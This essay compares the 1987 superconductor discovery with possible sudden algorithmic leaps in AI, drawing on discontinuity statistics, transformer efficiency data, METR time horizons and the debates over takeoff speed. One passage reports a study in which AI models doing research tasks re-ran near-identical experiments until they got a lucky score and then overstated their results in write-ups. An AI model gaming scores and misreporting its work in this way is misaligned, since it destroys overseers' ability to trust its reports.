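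| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a span | A very valuable crossing and a new design theory | 1 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | A new phenomenon and vast spending | 5 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | Rockets reached the necessary range | 4 |
| YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | A new class of materials | 2 |

Six of the ten jumps score 2 or less, so a large jump does not require a fundamentally new approach. A high score also does not imply a discovery. The first transatlantic telegraph scores 5 because an electric cable is very different from a ship, but telegraphs already worked on land.

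The flight and the missile both depended on a threshold. Aircraft had been improving since 1903, but could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Nobody could have predicted YBCO from an earlier trend, but Grace thinks that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted the missile's jump.

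Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison. They exploited nuclear fission, which physicists had discovered only a few years earlier, and were thousands of times as powerful by weight as chemical explosives. But building them also required the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, which rules out starting small. YBCO seems to be the only one of the ten that came from a discovery without a large construction project or a lot of money.

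### Is basic science especially prone to jumps?

The project's totals suggest that basic science is not unusually prone to jumps, although two discovery-driven cases out of ten might suggest that it is. AI Impacts separates "technical" measures, such as light intensity, from "product" measures, which concern things people use. It calls a measure a "feature" if it is desirable but far from the whole purpose of the work.

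| Type of measure | Trends | Discontinuities | Average per trend | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Product feature | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 13 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

Product features had more than four times as many discontinuities per trend as technical features, but were less than twice as likely to have any. Most of the gap therefore comes from a few trends that jumped repeatedly. Two overlapping measures of the size of Royal Navy ships account for 19 of the 73 discontinuities. Grace notes that all 19 disappear if one expects ship size to follow a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster as it approaches a fixed date.

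The technical average is just as fragile, because superconducting temperature had four discontinuities, which seems to be half of the technical total. The two groups look much more alike if one counts only large and robust discontinuities. Two of the eight technical trends had one (superconductors and explosives), compared with ten of the other 30, a difference that means very little with so few trends.

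Another problem is that AI Impacts relied on suggested cases. Grace points out that people may be better at spotting jumps in some kinds of trend than in others, which would make the groups appear to differ even if they don't. A record-size building or ship is easy to notice, while a jump in an obscure physical quantity may be known only to specialists. The totals are therefore only weak evidence against the idea that basic science is especially prone to jumps.

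### From a record temperature to a usable wire

The jump in Tc did not bring a similar jump in the use of superconductors. A useful wire must also be long, flexible and affordable, and carry a large current in a strong magnetic field. OTA drew this lesson from older superconductors, whose users preferred materials that were easy to handle and manufacture over those with the highest Tc. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911 but had no practical material until the 1960s.

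Cuprates are especially hard to turn into wire. They are brittle ceramics, and an ordinary piece consists of many small crystals. Current flows much more easily along the copper-oxide layers than across them, and it passes poorly from one crystal to the next unless the layers line up. Manufacturers first packed bismuth cuprate powder into silver tubes, which they drew and rolled into flat tape. Later they learned to grow a thin film of YBCO or a similar compound on metal tape whose surface was prepared so that the crystals line up as they form.

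In 1990 most observers expected wide commercial use to take 10 to 20 years, according to OTA. American companies in its survey expected their first products in 1992 on average, and Japanese companies in 2000. OTA thought the older superconductors would remain the only realistic choice for strong magnets and electric generators for the foreseeable future. Research on applications also grew later than basic research. *Bridging Superconductors with UN Development Goals* (2024) found 3 papers on applications of superconductors in 1986, 44 in 1990 and 551 in 1997.

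Cuprates now have practical but still limited uses. Several cities have tried cuprate power cables up to about a kilometre long, cooled with liquid nitrogen. Most hospital MRI scanners still use niobium–titanium, an alloy that works at liquid-helium temperatures.

The most ambitious use is in magnets for fusion reactors, which have to confine extremely hot gas. In September 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems ran a large test magnet made with YBCO-type tape at 20 tesla, several times the field of a hospital scanner. The company has since been building an experimental reactor, SPARC, that uses magnets of this kind. The magnets run at about 20 K instead of using the liquid-nitrogen cooling that made YBCO famous, because the tape carries far more current in a strong field at the lower temperature.

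## What does the case suggest about algorithmic breakthroughs in AI?

The discovery of high-temperature superconductors shows that a mature field can overlook a much better family of solutions, and that a few people can find it on a small budget. It is weaker evidence that a better method would immediately cause a jump in AI performance, because performance also depends on computing power, data and tuning. Past AI breakthroughs seem to have put performance at most a few years ahead of its trend. But AI now improves so fast that a jump equal to less than a year of progress on trend could still be very important.

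### The argument by analogy

An argument from the cuprates to AI needs four premises:

1. Much better families of AI methods may exist that nobody has discovered.
2. A small group could find one without spending much.
3. Performance could leap as soon as the group found it.
4. Other groups could copy the method within weeks.

If all four hold, AI could advance very far with almost no warning, and several organisations could have the new ability before governments had time to respond.

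Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, ranked high-temperature superconductivity as the second most interesting case found so far, after nuclear weapons. The same article lists reasons why some observers expect a massive jump in AI: software seems open to groundbreaking insights, developers can use a new algorithm quickly without building factories first, the basic ingredients of intelligence may be simple, and AI might speed up its own development. The last reason does not apply to the cuprates, since a superconductor does not help anyone find the next one.

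Grace was reporting these reasons, not endorsing them, and five more years of case studies did not settle the point about insights.

### How well does AI fit the premises?

Better methods very probably remain to be found. Physicists had a successful theory of superconductivity and decades of data, yet most expected a maximum transition temperature less than half of what YBCO reached. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how capable a learning algorithm can be, so they have even less reason to rule out a leap. But this only means that a leap is possible. Physicists have searched for new families of superconductors since 1987, and none has beaten the cuprates at ambient pressure.

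It is less clear that a small group could find such a method with few resources. Bednorz and Müller had little competition in their area of chemistry, whereas many people work on AI, and somebody has probably tried most of the ideas that are obvious and take few resources to test. A crowded field may still miss some ideas, because researchers tend to concentrate on whatever already works, as the groups improving niobium alloys did.

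Small tests are also less informative in AI than in superconductivity. A speck of YBCO superconducts at the same temperature as a tonne of it, so Wu and two students could see the full gain in a small sample. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that some AI methods help more as models get larger. In a small experiment, such a method may show only a modest gain, or even do worse than the method it would replace.

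The premise that performance would leap at once seems the weakest of the four. Critical temperature is a natural property of a material, and the record is the highest value found in any material tested, so a single good compound can raise it even if nothing else in the field improves. An AI method, however, needs enough computing power, suitable data and a lot of tuning to produce good results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as far as developers have the computing power to exploit them. In that case, a leap in algorithms would bring only limited gains until developers had built up more computing power. These requirements limit the size of a jump but do not rule one out, because AI companies already own huge data centres, and a method suited to them could show much of its benefit in one training run.

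An AI breakthrough might take longer to copy than YBCO did in 1987. Laboratories could analyse a sample of YBCO to learn what it was, but an AI company can sell access to a model while keeping its training method secret. Such secrets may not last long, however. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, with a description of its method, in January 2025. Four months is longer than the few days some laboratories needed to isolate YBCO, but it would still leave governments little time.

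### Were past AI breakthroughs jumps?

AI Impacts examined two AI cases and found no discontinuity of ten years in either. One was AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in labelling photographs and drew many researchers to deep learning. AI Impacts compared its error rate with those from the contest's previous two years, and got the same result using either the logarithm or the inverse of the error rate. Grace describes AlexNet as only a few years ahead of a very short trend. In the other case, computer chess, the ratings of the best programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out.

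Two cases are a small sample, but a 2013 survey by Grace suggests the same conclusion. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) summarises its findings for chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. Better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, usually in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. Grace thought these estimates were probably too high for algorithms in general, partly because problems with fast progress get more attention.

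**The transformer.** More recent evidence suggests that a few changes produced most of the efficiency gains in language models. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

They began with a small model, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components changed that amount by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the best design of the early 2010s, but the combined components produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

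Next, they trained two designs at a range of sizes. The older one, the LSTM, reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can relate all the words in a passage to one another at once. Most current language models are based on it. Its advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating the curves gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets. At 2023 budgets, the switch from LSTMs to an early form of transformer gave a 352-fold gain by itself.

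A further 3.7-fold gain came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. They conclude that algorithmic progress is "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest.

The exact 2023 figures are uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond the largest model the group trained, which had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They are also sensitive to how well LSTMs would perform at large scale, which few people have studied. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better training data, which the group did not test, may explain part of the gap.

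Whether the transformer was a jump like YBCO depends on the measure. The other gains in training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues counted come to about 9.5-fold over 11 years, or 23% a year. At that rate, the transformer's 77-fold gain would have taken about 21 years, which would make the transformer a moderate discontinuity. The jump looks much smaller when measured by performance, because developers were also increasing the computation they used by a factor of 4.1 a year, and about three more years of that growth would have brought a similar benefit.

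The transformer's lead over the LSTM also kept growing for years as developers spent more on training, whereas YBCO showed its full gain at once. One discovery can therefore account for most of a field's progress without causing a sudden jump in performance.

Reasoning models look more like a change in the rate of progress than a jump. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to these models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation. That is less than two years of growth at 4.1-fold a year, and the new models cost much more to run.

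METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that in its original data the horizon doubled smoothly about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's updated data, estimates that the horizon grew about 3-fold a year before 2024 and has grown about 10-fold a year since.

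Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for expecting very fast AI progress in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. By August, progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but without any very large jumps.

### Could AI find the next method itself?

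If AI could invent better training methods, it would greatly increase the number of cheap searches for a new family. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could do this at the research group Epoch AI. They gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each, with no internet access, and asked each to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

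Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15% after an adjustment for slower training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did not fully match it either. This suggests that even carrying out a known idea can be hard. But this is only one task, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

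AI may already be speeding up research in less original ways. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, but it has no decisive evidence. If METR is right, self-improvement has so far sped up progress rather than produced a single leap.

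### Why ten years is a poor yardstick for AI

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes them look small in a field that was already moving fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 3.6 months. A ten-year discontinuity would then require:

120 months ÷ 3.6 months per doubling = 33.3 doublings

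2^33.3 ≈ 10 billion

The best public models can handle tasks of up to about 27 hours. Ten billion times that is about 135 million years of full-time work. A "large" discontinuity, equal to a hundred years of progress, would multiply the time horizon by about 10^100.

The cuprate jump looks smaller by the same calculation. YBCO multiplied the record temperature by about 2.7, and METR's time horizon grows by that factor every five months.

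The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a similar result. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above both the previous record of 169 and the existing trend. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, five points equal about four months of progress, before subtracting the time since the previous record. A ten-year discontinuity would require a rise of at least 140 points in one release.

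The absence of ten-year jumps in recent AI is therefore not very reassuring. If a new method raised the time horizon overnight from 27 hours (about three working days) to 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks), it could transform many jobs, but the jump would count as a discontinuity of at most one year.

Counting multiples instead of years would help, but equal multiples are not always equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has steps of equal size, which weakens any claim about the size of a leap. Even for temperature, which has a fixed unit, switching from degrees to percentages changed the YBCO figure from 140 years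 to 33.

### Would a better method arrive suddenly?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, expects that a breakthrough might cause a similar jump in AI. One of his main examples is human evolution. Human brains are only about three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees and have a similar basic design, but humans can do science and build rockets. He infers that a modest change to a mind might have enormous effects. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology. AI developers are aiming directly at useful abilities, so he expects them to find and sell weaker versions first.

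Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this at length in 2021. Much of their disagreement concerns how thoroughly people search for improvements. Christiano expects heavy investment to use up the easy gains early and keep progress fairly smooth. Yudkowsky thinks that even important fields leave large gains untouched for years.

The cuprates support Yudkowsky's view, since physicists overlooked these layered copper oxides for years. Christiano's side can answer that very few people were looking, and that AI developers have much stronger incentives to search. That answer seems right, but it depends on those developers looking beyond the methods that already make money.

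Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom*, makes a more specific case for a sudden jump. Byrnes thinks the human brain relies on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet worked out and that today's language models lack. Byrnes guesses that once researchers have a version that does anything impressive, they might need only 0 to 30 person-years more work to build AI far better than humans at nearly everything. Such AI might also need relatively little computing power, which would remove the main obstacle to an immediate leap.

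The brain shows that some very capable learning method exists, but not that the method is simple or that its first working version would be nearly complete. The transformer, the best-documented new family in AI so far, needed years of investment before most of its advantage appeared.

Christiano and others also argue that a method which improves faster than the old one usually starts out worse, so people have time to notice as it catches up in public. The cuprates fit this only partly. The first known cuprate, LBCO, took the record at once, and forecasters had no earlier cuprate trend to watch. But the first samples lost all their resistance only at temperatures well below the alloys' record, and the biggest gain came a year later, from follow-up work. Someone who took LBCO seriously in 1986 would have had only a few months' warning of YBCO.

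Another objection is that nuclear weapons and superconductors exploited new physical phenomena, while AI is software made of many parts that improve separately. Yudkowsky and Byrnes could answer that a learning algorithm can also be a discovery, and that one missing part may hold back all the others. Nobody can settle this without knowing what the better method is. The history of the transformer partly supports each side, because one new design mattered far more than the rest but improved performance gradually.

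Base rates don't depend on these arguments about mechanism. Nuño Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology instead of starting with suspected jumps. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity and 13 might have had one, and called 12 of these big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in 32% of its hand-picked trends. Both figures suggest that big jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

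Past rates of discontinuities are a poor guide to when a jump in AI might come. The trends AI Impacts studied averaged about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, which implies a 1% chance in a given decade. But 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities, and at that rate a measure of AI that set a new record every month would reach one in about six years. Sempere's 24% is a reasonable starting point for estimating whether AI will ever see a big jump, but it gives no good reason to expect one, or to rule one out, in the next few years.
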